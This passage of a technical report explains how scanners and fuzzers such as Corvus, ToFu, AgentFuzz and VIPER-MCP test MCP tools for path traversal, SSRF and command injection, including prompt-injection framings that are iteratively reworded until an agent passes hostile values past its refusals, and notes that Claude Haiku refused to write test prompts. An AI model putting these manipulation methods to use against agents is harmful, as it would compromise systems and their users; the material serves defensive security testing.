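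A stand-in like this can show whether a model would call send_email with a stranger's address, but it can't reveal a flaw in the code of the shop's real send_email. If PyRIT tests the finished assistant, it can't observe the real tools running. Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) gives the example of an agent that replies "I will disable the firewall". PyRIT can score the reply but can't detect whether the agent called a tool. PyRIT can observe calls to functions that the tester has registered, since it runs those itself, so the Alliance's broader statement that PyRIT cannot observe tool calls is too strong.

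PyRIT still had no support for MCP in May 2026, when the contributor ValbuenaVC (2026) wrote in *FEAT* that MCP servers "are not a recognized concept" in the toolkit and proposed adding support. Microsoft's hosted red-teaming service had already moved towards agents by then. In November 2025, Microsoft (2025) added tests for prohibited and high-risk actions, but organised them by type of risk, not by tool.

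Promptfoo can test a tool's arguments either through a model or by calling the tool directly. Its *MCP Security Testing Guide* describes three setups: prompting a model connected to the server, doing the same with a malicious second server added, and calling tools directly without a model. For a direct call, the tester writes the tool's name and arguments. For the tests that use a model, Promptfoo's *MCP Plugin* generates prompts, including some meant to make an agent reveal hidden functions or call tools it shouldn't.

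Promptfoo also lets the tester exclude tools by name, and the Burp extension has a switch for each tool. These controls are useful when a tool deletes data or charges a card. But the scan's record should still list excluded tools as untested, or the coverage figure will be too high.

To test for command injection and SSRF, the commercial web scanners Invicti and Escape put an address of their own in the prompt and wait for the application to contact it. A request to that address shows that something ran, regardless of the model's reply, which gives them an advantage over a scanner that judges only the reply. The request doesn't show which tool made it, so if the shop had two tools that could reach the internet, the scanner would need more information to fill in the right record.

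Escape's documentation also leaves it unclear whether the scanner tests each tool it finds. One of its six checks asks for the list of tools, but the checks run independently and in parallel, each with prepared prompts, and the documentation describes no later step that writes tests for each listed tool. Invicti describes attempts to call tools with manipulated parameters, which is closer to testing each entry point, but it doesn't publish how many of the listed tools a scan normally reaches.

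"MCP support" in a scanner's release notes can mean that a model can use the scanner as a tool, rather than that the scanner can test other tools. For example, PortSwigger's *All releases* announces an MCP server that lets applications such as Claude Code start scans in Burp Suite DAST, the company's automated scanner, and review the results.

The shop would probably need two scanners and a log to fill in both columns of the record for fetch_page. ZAP or the Burp extension could make the direct calls if the tool is on an MCP server, while garak or Invicti could supply prompts for the model. The log has to come from the application or the tool server, and it should record the name and arguments of every call. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends comparing such a log with the model's replies. Promptfoo's *MCP (Model Context Protocol) Provider* describes a similar log of each call's name,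 input, output and errors, but that log covers calls made through Promptfoo's own connection to a model. The shop's developers would have to add their own logging to the assistant that customers use.

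## How does a scanner test a tool by calling it directly?

A scanner fills in the direct-call column of a tool's record by sending tools/call requests directly to the server. The test doesn't depend on a model to call the tool, so the scanner can repeat it thousands of times.

### Building a test call

Suppose the shop has moved its four tools to an MCP server and a scanner is testing read_attachment. The declaration lists one required argument, path, which must be a string. The scanner starts with a harmless value, such as the path of a receipt that the tester has uploaded:

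```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "read_attachment",
    "arguments": { "path": "uploads/receipt.pdf" }
  }
}
```

(A real request has a few more fields, such as an ID number.) If the text of the receipt comes back, the call has reached the tool's code and the scanner has a baseline. It then repeats the call with the path of a file outside the upload folder. For send_email, which takes three arguments, the scanner would keep two at harmless values and change only the third, so that it can trace any difference in the result to that argument.

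The argument types in the schema do little to help the scanner choose a hostile value. The arguments `path`, `url` and `query` are all strings, but the scanner should test `path` with a file outside the folder, `url` with an internal address, and `query` with text that would change the SQL. It has to infer which kind of value to send from the argument's name and description. Testing with hostile values suits most of the known flaws. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, collected 53 reported vulnerabilities in 45 MCP servers and classed 81% of them as taint-style, meaning that untrusted input reaches a sink without adequate checks.

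Testing each argument with one hostile value is rarely enough. Shi and colleagues describe a tool in the Markdownify server that converts a web page to text and at first checked only that the URL wasn't empty. A contributor then blocked internal addresses, but a user pointed out that attackers could still bypass the new check. A scanner that tried only the most obvious internal address would probably have passed the patched version. The same address can be written in several ways, and a filter may recognise only one.

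The scanner also has to interpret errors. The Model Context Protocol specification distinguishes protocol errors, such as an unknown tool or a malformed request, from tool execution errors, such as a failed input check or a failure in a service the tool depends on. After a protocol error, the hostile value has probably not reached the tool's code, so the scanner should record the test as "not reached". An execution error may mean that read_attachment correctly rejected the path, or that the tool couldn't log in to its file store and would have failed with any path. The baseline call separates these cases, because the harmless path also fails if the tool can't log in.

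Some tools need more than one call. The specification gives the example of a shopping cart, where create_basket returns an ID that add_item requires. If the scanner invents an ID, it may test only the ID check and none of the code behind it. A server can also request more information from the user before finishing, and the scanner then has to supply an answer.

When ZAP added MCP support in May 2026, it had only general rules for web APIs and none for risks specific to MCP, such as hostile tool descriptions. The Burp extension that Hendy describes tests each argument for path traversal and remote code execution.

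### Deciding whether the call exposed a flaw

Direct-call scanners commonly use four oracles, each of which can mislead:

| Oracle | Sign of a flaw | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Response size | the reply is much longer than the baseline | the search happened to match more records |
| Response time | the reply takes much longer than the baseline | the server or network was busy |
| Contact with the tester's server | that server logs a request carrying the test's code | the tool's job is to contact outside addresses |
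| Hook on a sink | added code records the hostile value reaching a dangerous operation | the operation is the tool's stated purpose |

The first three work from outside. A hook has to run inside the tool's process, so the tester needs a copy of the server.

Corvus, Padilla's scanner, compared response sizes to test lectorium-corpus-mcp, a public server whose search tool passed its query unchecked to a database. Corvus sent a value that would make the search condition true for every record, and the reply was much larger than the baseline. Padilla concluded, without reading or keeping any of the documents, that the tool had an SQL injection flaw. The maintainer has released a patch. A tester can also send a nearly identical value that makes the condition false, to rule out an ordinary search that happened to match many records. If the size of the reply changes with the condition, the database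 is almost certainly running the value as SQL.

Corvus detected the SSRF case by timing. A server called epwforge had a tool, fetch_url, that accepted any address. Corvus gave it the address of Amazon's cloud metadata service, an internal service where a machine can obtain its cloud credentials. The reply took 11.9 seconds, against 0.3 seconds for the baseline. The difference exceeded the 5-second threshold, which Padilla had set by experiment. The remedy was a list of approved domains.

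The delay is good evidence that the tool tried to connect to an internal address. Padilla also infers that the metadata service was reachable and its credentials therefore accessible, but this seems less certain. A metadata service normally answers within milliseconds, so a wait of almost twelve seconds could equally come from a connection attempt that got no answer. The paper also describes the baseline inconsistently, both as a call to an unreachable address and as a benign request. The missing check is a flaw in any case. Only the content of the reply could show whether credentials were at risk, and Padilla deliberately did not collect it.

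A tool that contacts a server the tester controls gives clearer evidence than timing does. The Burp extension checks for this contact, as Invicti and Escape do, but puts the server's address in a tool's argument instead of a prompt. Burp Collaborator, a PortSwigger service, supplies the addresses and records any request to them. For fetch_page, only contact with an internal test server would be evidence of SSRF. The shop can set up such a server for its own scan, but an outsider such as Padilla could not, which helps explain the use of timing.

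### Corvus on 414 public servers

Each of Corvus's 34 modules looks for a particular weakness, such as command injection or a credential in an error message. Corvus gives every finding a confidence score from 0 to 100. Direct evidence that code ran scores 85 or more, a large timing difference scores 71 to 84, a moderate timing difference scores 40 to 70, and a suspicious phrase alone scores less than 40. Corvus leaves findings below 40 out of its main report. Padilla checked those of 70 or more by hand and, for the most severe ones, also ran a separate demonstration against the live server. The thresholds are rules of thumb, so a score of 80 does not mean an 80% chance that the flaw is real.

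In July 2026, Padilla ran Corvus on 414 public servers and reported 68 flaws to their maintainers through GitHub's advisory system. Nineteen of the advisories were public when the paper appeared, and the other 49 were under embargo to give maintainers time to fix the flaws.

The paper also counts the servers affected in each category, including 38 for command injection, 29 for SSRF and 47 for tool poisoning (hostile instructions in a tool's description). The counts for all categories except authentication add up to 275, about four times the number of advisories. The difference may include false alarms, minor findings or several copies of the same program, but the paper does not break it down.

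Padilla has not measured what share of each module's findings are real (precision) or what share of the real flaws it finds (recall), and warns that the module counts are only estimates. The 68 advisories are better evidence because each passed a manual check. But one researcher built the scanner, ran it and did all the checking, and Padilla acknowledges the risk of confirmation bias. Until someone else repeats the work, the study is strong evidence that such flaws exist on live servers, but it doesn't reliably show how common they are.

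### Missing authentication

Padilla sometimes calls the 380 of 414 servers that lacked OAuth unauthenticated, but they may still require a fixed token or an API key, a secret string that the client sends with each request. In the third of Padilla's four discovery runs, 106 of the 464 confirmed servers, or 23%, let a caller use their tools without any credential.

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguished servers without OAuth from servers without any authentication, using a larger sample of 7,973 live servers. About 30% used OAuth, 29% used a fixed token or API key, and 41% had no authentication. More than two-fifths of the roughly 70% without OAuth therefore still required a credential. The two studies found and tested servers in different ways, and neither study's percentage is a reliable rate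 for all public servers.

A scanner can test for missing authentication by calling a harmless tool with a valid credential, an invalid one, and none. It should make a real call each time, because a server may list its tools to anyone but require a key to run them. The harm from a missing login depends on the tools behind it. Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled at random were tests or demonstrations, but one gave anyone who connected access to more than 5,000 customer records. Across the 640 confirmed servers, Padilla counts 687 tools advertised as able to run shell commands without authentication. That count is based largely on the tools' names, descriptions and parameters, so it doesn't show that all 687 would run an attacker's command.

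Servers that use OAuth can also be insecure. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 of them and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in all. Many could leak data or let an attacker take over a user's account. Of the 2,428 servers with OAuth, these 119 were the ones the researchers could test from end to end, so the result may not apply to the rest. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional, so a scanner has to report missing authentication as a risk that depends on the tools, not as a breach of the standard.

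### ToFu's use of the tool's description

Fuzzers traditionally look for crashes, but a tool can do something dangerous without crashing. If read_attachment opens the server's password file and returns the text, the call completes without an error. This is a flaw only because the tool is supposed to open just customers' uploads. ToFu, the fuzzer that Ananto and colleagues presented in October 2026, can catch such failures because it checks a tool's behavior against the tool's description.

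The webpage-screenshot-mcp server, for example, has a tool that takes a URL and returns a picture of the page. Its code checks only that the URL is well formed. When ToFu gave it a URL for a file on the server's own disk, the tool returned a picture of the file and a message that the screenshot had succeeded. A crash detector would not have caught this, and the URL was valid under the schema. Only the word "webpage" in the description indicates that the tool should have refused.

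ToFu's checks are called sanitizers. In web development, a sanitizer usually cleans input, but here it is a test with four parts. The one for path traversal works like this:

- Applicability: the check suits arguments that hold file paths, with names such as path, file or dir.
- Adversarial inputs: ToFu supplies paths that climb out of the permitted folder, including disguised ones.
- Expected property: every file that the tool opens must lie inside the folder.
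- Observations: ToFu records each file that the tool opens.

ToFu has 74 sanitizers and makes its observations with 21 tracers, which are hooks on sinks such as the functions that open files, run commands or connect to a network. The path check converts each recorded path to its full form, following any links, before comparing it with the permitted folder, so disguising the path doesn't help an attacker. The tester has to specify the permitted folder because it depends on how the server is set up.

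The tracers work only inside servers written in Python. For JavaScript servers, and as a second check on Python ones, ToFu looks at whether the tool accepted a value that it should have refused. If *x* is the value, *V*(*x*) means that the sanitizer considers it invalid, and *T*(*x*) is the result of running the tool on it, ToFu reports a candidate bug when

*V*(*x*) and not Reject(*T*(*x*)).

This is how it found the screenshot flaw, since that server is written in JavaScript.

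Before fuzzing each tool, ToFu uses GPT-4.1 to choose suitable sanitizers and write about eleven seeds, the starting inputs that the fuzzer will vary. ToFu then calls the tool about 43 times a second for 60 seconds, without using a model. It keeps the arguments valid under the schema and favours inputs that reach new parts of the code.

The LLM influences whether ToFu reports a bug, although, as Ananto and colleagues stress, it never makes the final decision. When it chooses a sanitizer of the second type, it also writes the rule for how the tool should respond to the hostile value. The rule can require an error, allow a harmless fallback such as an empty list, or allow the tool to accept the value. If the LLM misreads the description, ToFu will apply the wrong rule. Of the 508 candidate bugs, 182 were flagged because a tool reported success with a value it should have refused. For the other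 326, ToFu had detected the dangerous operation itself or found the hostile value unescaped in the output.

Developers also often promise very little in their tool descriptions. Shi and colleagues read the declarations of 1,856 tools on 100 popular servers and found that 65% of the descriptions stated only the tool's basic function, while 7% mentioned a security restriction. The declarations gave more detail about arguments, with limits on use for 77% of them but security restrictions for fewer than 2%. ToFu therefore often has to infer a promise that the developer never wrote down. This is easy for a tool that takes pictures of web pages but much harder for one described only as "opens a file".

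Shi and colleagues propose adding security guidance to tool descriptions so that models refuse hostile calls. This guidance would give a fuzzer like ToFu clearer claims to test. It would not stop a direct call, because the attacker can ignore the description.

### What ToFu found

The researchers reproduced the 508 candidates and read the code to check whether the behaviour was intended. They rejected 103 as not vulnerable and removed 152 duplicates, which left 253 bugs on 118 servers:

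| Type | Verified bugs | What the tool does |
|---|---|---|
| Reflected output | 115 | returns markup from an argument without making it harmless |
| Path traversal | 64 | opens a file outside the permitted folder |
| Log injection | 58 | copies line breaks into its log, so that an attacker can forge entries |
| SSRF | 7 | connects to an internal address |
| Data exfiltration | 5 | reads a sensitive file and sends it out in the same call |
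| Command injection | 3 | runs part of an argument as a command |
| Leftover temporary file | 1 | fails to delete a file after the call |

Reflected output and log injection make up 173 of the 253, or 68%. The harm they do depends on what happens to the text afterwards. Reflected markup can run as a script if a browser displays it, but not if a program treats it as plain text. The researchers rate log injection as low impact where the log holds only debugging output. The results therefore don't show that an attacker could take over 118 servers. The 64 path traversal bugs are more serious because they may let an attacker read or overwrite files unrelated to the tool's job.

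Ananto and colleagues also ran ToFu with parts removed. The counts in this table are candidates that nobody checked by hand:

| Version of ToFu | All candidates | Path traversal | Reflected output and log injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, first run | 436 | 100 | 287 |
| Standard seeds in place of the LLM's | 396 | 91 | 257 |
| No LLM choice of sanitizers | 311 | 0 | 301 |
| No LLM | 293 | 0 | 289 |
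| No seeds | 244 | 1 | 195 |

Ananto and colleagues point out that ToFu keeps about two-thirds of its candidates without an LLM. However, 289 of the 293 remaining candidates are reflected output or log injection, and ToFu loses every candidate for path traversal, SSRF and command injection. Most of the serious findings therefore depend on the LLM's choice of sanitizers. The LLM's seeds matter less because standard seeds recover most of the candidates, though using no seeds loses more candidates than any other change. Removing the tracers loses 63 candidates, almost all of them on Python servers.

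A scanner could avoid relying on the LLM's choice by running all 74 sanitizers on every tool. When the researchers tried this, the number of reports more than doubled, and over 90% of those on newly flagged tools were false. But it also revealed 13 real bugs that ToFu had missed. Five were SSRF flaws in a WordPress server written in JavaScript, where the LLM had chosen a tracer that works only in Python.

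Three runs of the complete version found similar numbers of candidate bugs (436, 428 and 427), but only 342 appeared in all three. Any two runs shared 75% to 81% of their combined candidates. The LLM's replies were identical each time, so the differences came from the fuzzer's random choices. A bug that is missing from the next scan may therefore still be present. To check, the tester should replay the exact call that exposed it, which ToFu saves.

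A scanner can also find more bugs if it runs for longer. ToFu found 231 of the verified bugs within its 60-second limit and the other 22 only in longer runs, after 2 to 70 minutes. Only 34 of the 273 servers had a longer run, so the rest may well have more bugs to find.

### Testing without doing damage

At its usual speed, ToFu calls a tool about 2,600 times a minute, and each call can have real effects. Four servers affected the researchers' own machine during fuzzing. UltimateCoderMCP deleted files outside its workspace, obsidian-mcp followed a path out of the notes folder it was supposed to stay in, tmux-mcp closed terminal sessions it didn't own, and DesktopCommanderMCP started new processes without limit. Ananto and colleagues cite these incidents as a reason to run each fuzzer inside Bubblewrap, a Linux sandbox they set up to keep the program from changing the main file system.

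Other test systems use similar isolation. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) describes a scanner that can run some tools in a restricted environment with one data folder, a few chosen settings and, by default, no unrestricted network access. Other tools have to run as ordinary programs, which the paper recommends putting inside Docker or Bubblewrap. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) places each MCP server in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and processes, and logs every request the server sends to outside services. A scanner can also use such a log to check whether an SSRF test succeeded.

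A sandbox protects the machine but not the services a tool can reach over the network. If the shop's send_email runs in a container with the real mail account, a scan can still send thousands of emails to customers. ZAP therefore advises testers to scan a test deployment when the tools have real side effects. For the shop, that would mean a mail server that delivers nothing, a database of invented orders and an internal web server used only for the scan.

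The tester can also plant fake secrets. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) tests whether file tools on public MCP servers can read more than they should, using only made-up credentials. For the shop, the tester could put a file containing a unique phrase outside the upload folder. If read_attachment returns the phrase, the tester has proved path traversal without exposing anything of value.

The test copy should keep the tool's real code and permissions and replace only the systems it connects to. If the tester blocks all network access, fetch_page will look safe from SSRF because its requests fail. If the test database account can only read, a scan may miss that the live account can delete tables.

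MCP tools can carry annotations that hint at whether a call is safe. In a post on the protocol's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026) explains the four main hints: whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call has any further effect, and whether the tool interacts with the outside world. If a tool has no annotations, a client should assume the worst on each. Only 325 of the 1,856 tools that Shi and colleagues examined had any annotations, and a server can label a tool that deletes files as read-only. The hints can help a tester decide which tools to call first, but the tester still needs a sandbox.

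Testing other people's live servers requires more restraint, because the tester can't replace the mail account or the database. Padilla ran no denial-of-service tests, limited simultaneous connections and kept no data from the servers. A value that seems harmless in one tool can do damage in another. The always-true condition that Corvus used on the document search only returned more records, but in a tool that deletes records, the same condition could delete all of them.

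## How does a scanner test a tool through the model?

In the sample record for fetch_page, the direct call exposed a flaw, but the test through the model ended in "not reached". Both results can be correct because a direct call tests the tool's code, while a test through the model checks whether someone who controls only text, such as a chat message or an uploaded file, can get a hostile value to that code. The second test matters most for tools that outsiders can't call directly, such as those on a local server or inside the assistant itself.

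An attack can fail when the model chooses a tool or at any later point before the attacker's value reaches the sink. Suppose the shop's assistant chooses read_attachment in 20% of attempts and copies the attacker's path unchanged in 25% of those. The path reaches the tool intact in 5% of attempts (0.20 × 0.25). A tester who records only that the attack failed can't tell whether to reword the request or change the path.

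### From HouYi to AgentFuzz

The first automated attacks of this kind did not target tools. In *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) tried the prompt injections known at the time on ten commercial applications and had partial success on only two. The injections failed where applications treated the injected text as data to analyse, accepted only certain formats, or worked in several steps and timed out.

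The researchers then built HouYi, which first uses an LLM to infer what an application does from ordinary exchanges with it. HouYi's prompts have three parts: text that fits the application's normal use, a separator that makes the model treat that text as finished, and the attacker's request. HouYi then uses the application's reply to revise the prompt. It worked on 31 of 36 applications, and ten vendors confirmed the findings.

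Later scanners kept this feedback loop but needed better evidence of whether an attack had worked. HouYi checked only the application's reply, for instance to see if it revealed the developer's hidden instructions. A reply is weak evidence of whether a tool ran, since an assistant can describe a file it never opened or run a tool without mentioning it.

AgentFuzz works backwards from the sink. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, designed it for LLM agents whose source code is available. It finds each place where the code calls a sink, traces the chain of functions that leads there, and gives their names to an LLM. Developers usually name functions after what they do, so the LLM can write a request that should make the agent use them. AgentFuzz runs the request and scores it:

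*F* = 0.5*S* + 0.5*D* − *P*

*S* is an LLM's rating, from 0 to 10, of how well the functions that ran match the chain leading to the sink. *D* is 1/*x*, where *x* is the shortest control-flow distance from the functions that ran to the sink. *P* penalizes reusing the same prompt or chain. Until the prompt reaches the sink, *D* is at most 1, so the LLM's rating dominates the score.

If the agent ran the wrong function, AgentFuzz then rewords the request. If the right function ran but a condition in the code stopped the value, AgentFuzz works out which value would satisfy the condition and changes the prompt to supply it. For example, one agent's search tool ran part of its argument as code only if the argument contained a certain keyword. AgentFuzz can work out that the keyword is needed, find the part of the prompt that the model copied into the argument, and insert the keyword there. Hooks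 on the sinks then record whether a harmless test value arrives.

On 20 popular open-source agents, AgentFuzz found 34 new flaws, all of which the researchers confirmed by hand. LLMSmith, the earlier static tool, found 10 of the 34 and raised 332 false alarms.

Liu and colleagues report that AgentFuzz found 97% of the known flaws, but 34 of the 35 flaws on their list were ones that AgentFuzz itself had discovered. They read the code at 83 of the places AgentFuzz had not flagged and found one real flaw, in which the agent stored the hostile text and ran it only in a later exchange. If that rate held for all of the nearly 800 unflagged places, AgentFuzz would have missed about ten flaws. One case is too few for a reliable estimate, but the true detection rate is probably below 97%.

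AgentFuzz still found 25 flaws without its two ways of changing prompts, but only 19 with generic first prompts, so its results depended heavily on aiming the first prompt at a particular function. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* applies the same approach to requests that make an agent use up its computing resources, and reports 36 new flaws in 16 of 20 agents.

### How VIPER-MCP gets from code to a prompt

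VIPER-MCP, the system built by Sun and colleagues, applies this approach to MCP servers. It begins with taint analysis, which treats every tool argument as attacker-controlled and follows it through the code. If the value can reach a sink without passing a check that the analysis recognises, VIPER-MCP raises an alert. It covers only command injection, SSRF and path traversal, so it would not look for SQL injection in the shop's search_orders.

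An alert gives a file and a line but not a tool, and one file may contain many tools. VIPER-MCP therefore runs a second set of searches, called anchor queries. One query lists every function with its first and last lines, and VIPER-MCP picks the smallest function that contains the line in the alert. Another repeats the data-flow search independently and records the functions at both ends. VIPER-MCP then builds a chain that links a tool to a type of flaw and a line of code. If several tools could lead to the same flaw, each gets its own chain.

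An LLM then receives the chain, the tool's argument schema and the relevant code, and writes a prompt in each of four styles:

- Minimal embedding puts the test value in a short, plain request.
- A verification request asks the model to check something.
- A diagnostic pretext presents the call as troubleshooting.
- Workflow framing makes the call one step of a larger task.

VIPER-MCP gives all four prompts to a proxy agent, an LLM that is connected to the server's tools and selects which to call. Inside the server, the runtime oracle hooks the sinks from the taint analysis and records whether the test value reaches them. Another LLM reads this evidence and gives each prompt two scores from 0 to 10. The structure score, *S*_str, measures whether the agent called the right tool. The parameter score, *S*_par, measures how far the value got towards the sink. The prompt with the highest total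 goes into a pool.

In each later round, VIPER-MCP takes a prompt from the pool and changes it with one of two mutators. If the agent called the wrong tool, the structure mutator rewrites the framing. If the agent called the right tool but the value didn't reach the sink, the parameter mutator changes only the value, so as not to spoil a framing that already works. Each mutation produces four new prompts, one in each style, and the best of them joins the pool.

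A prompt's fitness determines how likely VIPER-MCP is to choose it again:

*F* = *S*_str + *S*_par − *ρ* − *κ*

The penalty *ρ* grows by 0.5 each time VIPER-MCP chooses that prompt, and *κ* grows by 0.5 each time it chooses any prompt for the same chain. Suppose a prompt scores 9 and 3 and VIPER-MCP has chosen it twice. Its fitness is 12 − 1 − 1 = 10, so a new prompt that scores 6 and 5 for another chain now has a higher fitness, 11. VIPER-MCP draws at random from the five fittest prompts, with a greater chance for those with higher fitness, so it may still return to the first one.

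### One round on read_attachment

Suppose that read_attachment opens whatever path it receives, and that the tester has planted a file with a unique phrase outside the upload folder. The taint analysis raises an alert because the path reaches the file-opening function unchecked, and the anchor queries link the alert to read_attachment. VIPER-MCP then writes four prompts that ask for the planted file. The first round might go like this, with scores invented for the example:

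| Style | What the model does | *S*_str | *S*_par | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal embedding | refuses and calls no tool | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Verification request | calls search_orders | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Diagnostic pretext | calls read_attachment, but removes the folder from the path | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| Workflow framing | calls read_attachment with the path of the customer's receipt | 10 | 1 | 11 |

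The diagnostic prompt works best because its framing led the model to the right tool. In the next round, the parameter mutator keeps that framing and changes how the path is written. If the hook then records that the tool opened the planted file, the value has reached the sink. If the unique phrase also appears in the reply, the tester knows that an attacker could read the file's contents.

Models often change the values a scanner tries to send to a tool. In lanhu-mcp, a server for project messages, the vulnerable tool took a web address containing a project number and used the number in a file path without checking it. When VIPER-MCP replaced the number with a hostile value, the model changed it back to an ordinary number. VIPER-MCP needed five rounds to get the hostile value to the tool and detect its effect.

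VIPER-MCP needed eight rounds to trigger a command injection flaw in context-sync. By the third round the prompt contained the right value, but the model made it harmless before sending it to the server. VIPER-MCP detected this by comparing the prompt with the request the server received, then revised the prompt's framing until the model passed the value on unchanged. A scanner that checked only the replies could easily have reported the tool as safe.

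### How well VIPER-MCP performs

Sun and colleagues ran VIPER-MCP on 39,884 open-source MCP server repositories and found 106 new flaws. So far, 67 have received CVE numbers, the public identifiers for known vulnerabilities. The researchers counted a flaw only if the agent called the intended tool, the value reached the sink and the attack had an observable effect. Meeting these conditions is good evidence that the 106 flaws are real, but the scan doesn't show that the other repositories are safe.

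In a sample of 500 servers, the average run took about 15 minutes, including less than a minute and a half for static analysis. At that rate, scanning the whole collection on one machine would take about 14 months.

The researchers also compared VIPER-MCP with two other scanners on 130 vulnerable servers and 130 benign ones:

| Scanner | False alarms on benign servers | Missed vulnerable servers |
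|---|---|---|
| VIPER-MCP | 0 (0%) | 10 (7.7%) |
| MCPSafetyScanner | 56 (43.1%) | 83 (63.8%) |
| Cisco's MCP Scanner | 32 (24.6%) | 95 (73.1%) |

The 7.7% miss rate is probably too low, because VIPER-MCP had already found the flaws in 67 of the 130 vulnerable servers. The other 63 had publicly reported flaws. If VIPER-MCP found all 67 again, its ten misses were all among the other 63, a miss rate of 16%. The researchers also excluded servers in languages that VIPER-MCP doesn't support. They attribute the misses to kinds of flaw that it doesn't look for, such as SQL injection.

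The sampled benign servers had a similar mix of languages and numbers of tools, and two security experts had checked each one for exploitable flaws. The lack of false alarms is plausible, since VIPER-MCP needs evidence from a running sink before it reports anything. The other two scanners were at a disadvantage because MCPSafetyScanner probes servers without guidance from their code, and Cisco's scanner judged them mainly by their descriptions and settings. In a later test by Ananto and colleagues on 273 servers, VIPER-MCP's static stage flagged 48 and its agent confirmed flaws in 11.

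Sun and colleagues then removed parts of VIPER-MCP and repeated the test on the 130 vulnerable servers:

| Version | Servers with a confirmed flaw |
|---|---|
| Complete | 120 |
| One general mutator instead of two | 86 |
| No anchor queries | 85 |
| Next prompt chosen at random | 77 |

The choice of LLM mattered even more. The complete version used GPT-5.4 throughout. When the smaller GPT-5.4-mini wrote and scored the prompts, VIPER-MCP confirmed flaws on 83 to 88 servers, depending on which of five models served as the proxy agent. When Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote and scored them, it confirmed flaws on at most two, because Haiku usually refused to write the test prompts. A scan can therefore report no flaws because the scanner's own model refused to write prompts, so the log should record those refusals separately from refusals by the model under test.

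Changing the proxy agent made little difference, but assistants may still differ in how easy they are to attack. The shop's assistant has its own instructions, other tools to choose from and perhaps a step where a person approves each call. VIPER-MCP shows that an LLM agent can pass a hostile value to the flaw. To find out whether the shop's assistant would do so, the tester has to run the prompts on it and check its log of tool calls.

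### How many trials are enough?

A model can respond differently to the same prompt, so one failed attempt proves little. If each trial succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the trials are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Chance of success per trial | 5 trials | 20 trials | 100 trials |
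|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |

If an attack works 5% of the time, a scan of 20 trials would miss it more than a third of the time, and garak's default of five attempts per tool would miss it about three times in four. The tester needs 59 trials for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once.

If 100 trials produce no success, the same formula shows that *p* could still be about 3%, because an attack with that success rate would fail 100 times in a row about 5% of the time. At that rate, an attacker who also made 100 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

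These figures assume that every trial has the same chance of success, which is rarely true across different prompts. *The Great Pretender* (2026), a paper on jailbreaks, instead gives each harmful request its own probability of success and treats only repeated attempts at the same request as independent.

Shi and colleagues tested attacks on vulnerable MCP tools. Without any defence, 56.6% of their trials succeeded, and 63.9% of their attack prompts succeeded at least once. These percentages are consistent with three trials per prompt. If every trial had the same 56.6% chance of success, about 92% of the prompts should have worked at least once in three tries. The actual share was much lower, so most prompts seem to have worked nearly every time or not at all.

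*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gives similar evidence. CAISI tested five malicious tasks on an agent that used a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. If every attempt at every task had the same 57% chance of success, the rate would have risen to almost 100%.

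A tester who repeats one prompt 100 times therefore learns little about how other prompts would do. In another CAISI test, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while a new one that testers developed for that model succeeded 81% of the time. Testers should vary a prompt's wording as well as repeat it, especially if the model runs at temperature 0, which makes its replies to the same prompt nearly identical.

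The log shows which trials tested how the model handles the hostile path. Suppose the assistant called read_attachment in 60 of 100 trials, but never with that path. Only those 60 trials count as evidence, and the chance that the model copies the path when it calls the tool could still be about 5%. If it had never called the tool, the tester would have learned nothing about whether the path reaches the tool intact.

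### Why a refusal doesn't repair the code

The flaw may remain even if the assistant refuses every request for the planted file. Shi and colleagues propose SpellSmith, a system that encourages such refusals by adding security guidance to tool descriptions. It reads a tool's name, description and arguments and estimates how an attacker might misuse the tool. It then adds a warning to the description about the dangerous operation, the arguments an attacker may control and the requests the model should reject. Before each call, it also prompts the model to reconsider whether the call is safe.

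They tested SpellSmith with 792 attack prompts for 130 tools on 45 servers, using GPT-4o:

| Defence | Successful trials | Prompts that succeeded at least once |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.61% | 63.89% |
| Warning in the description | 6.69% | 9.09% |
| Reconsidering each call | 2.19% | 3.16% |
| Both | 0.04% | 0.13% |

These large reductions may come more from general caution than from accurate advice, because even a warning about the wrong kind of flaw reduced successful trials to 9.89%. The evaluation doesn't measure how often the extra caution stops legitimate calls. It also covers only one model, and results could differ with another model or with prompts written to get around the warnings.

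The warnings leave the server's code unchanged, so an attacker who gets past the model can still use the same unchecked path. AgentFuzz provides evidence of this. All 34 flaws it found were exploitable, but for 14 of them Liu and colleagues had to add prompt injection to get past the model's restrictions. One of the agents, Microsoft's TaskWeaver, relied on an instruction to reject requests that posed security risks.

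Refusals are still useful while developers repair a flaw. Among the reported MCP flaws that Shi and colleagues studied, fixes took an average of 37 days and changed about 204 lines of code. Four of the 41 fixes they examined left the flaw exploitable, so the tester should also repeat the direct call after a repair.

A check outside the model doesn't depend on the model following instructions. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) compared instructions in the prompt with a monitor, an ordinary program that blocks calls the user's request doesn't authorise, on two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. Instructions reduced the share of attacks that the models followed from 67% to 65% on the smaller model and from 86% to 55% on the larger. With the monitor, the models still attempted the attacker's call in 64% and 84% of cases, but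 the monitor let through only 1.3% and 7.7%.

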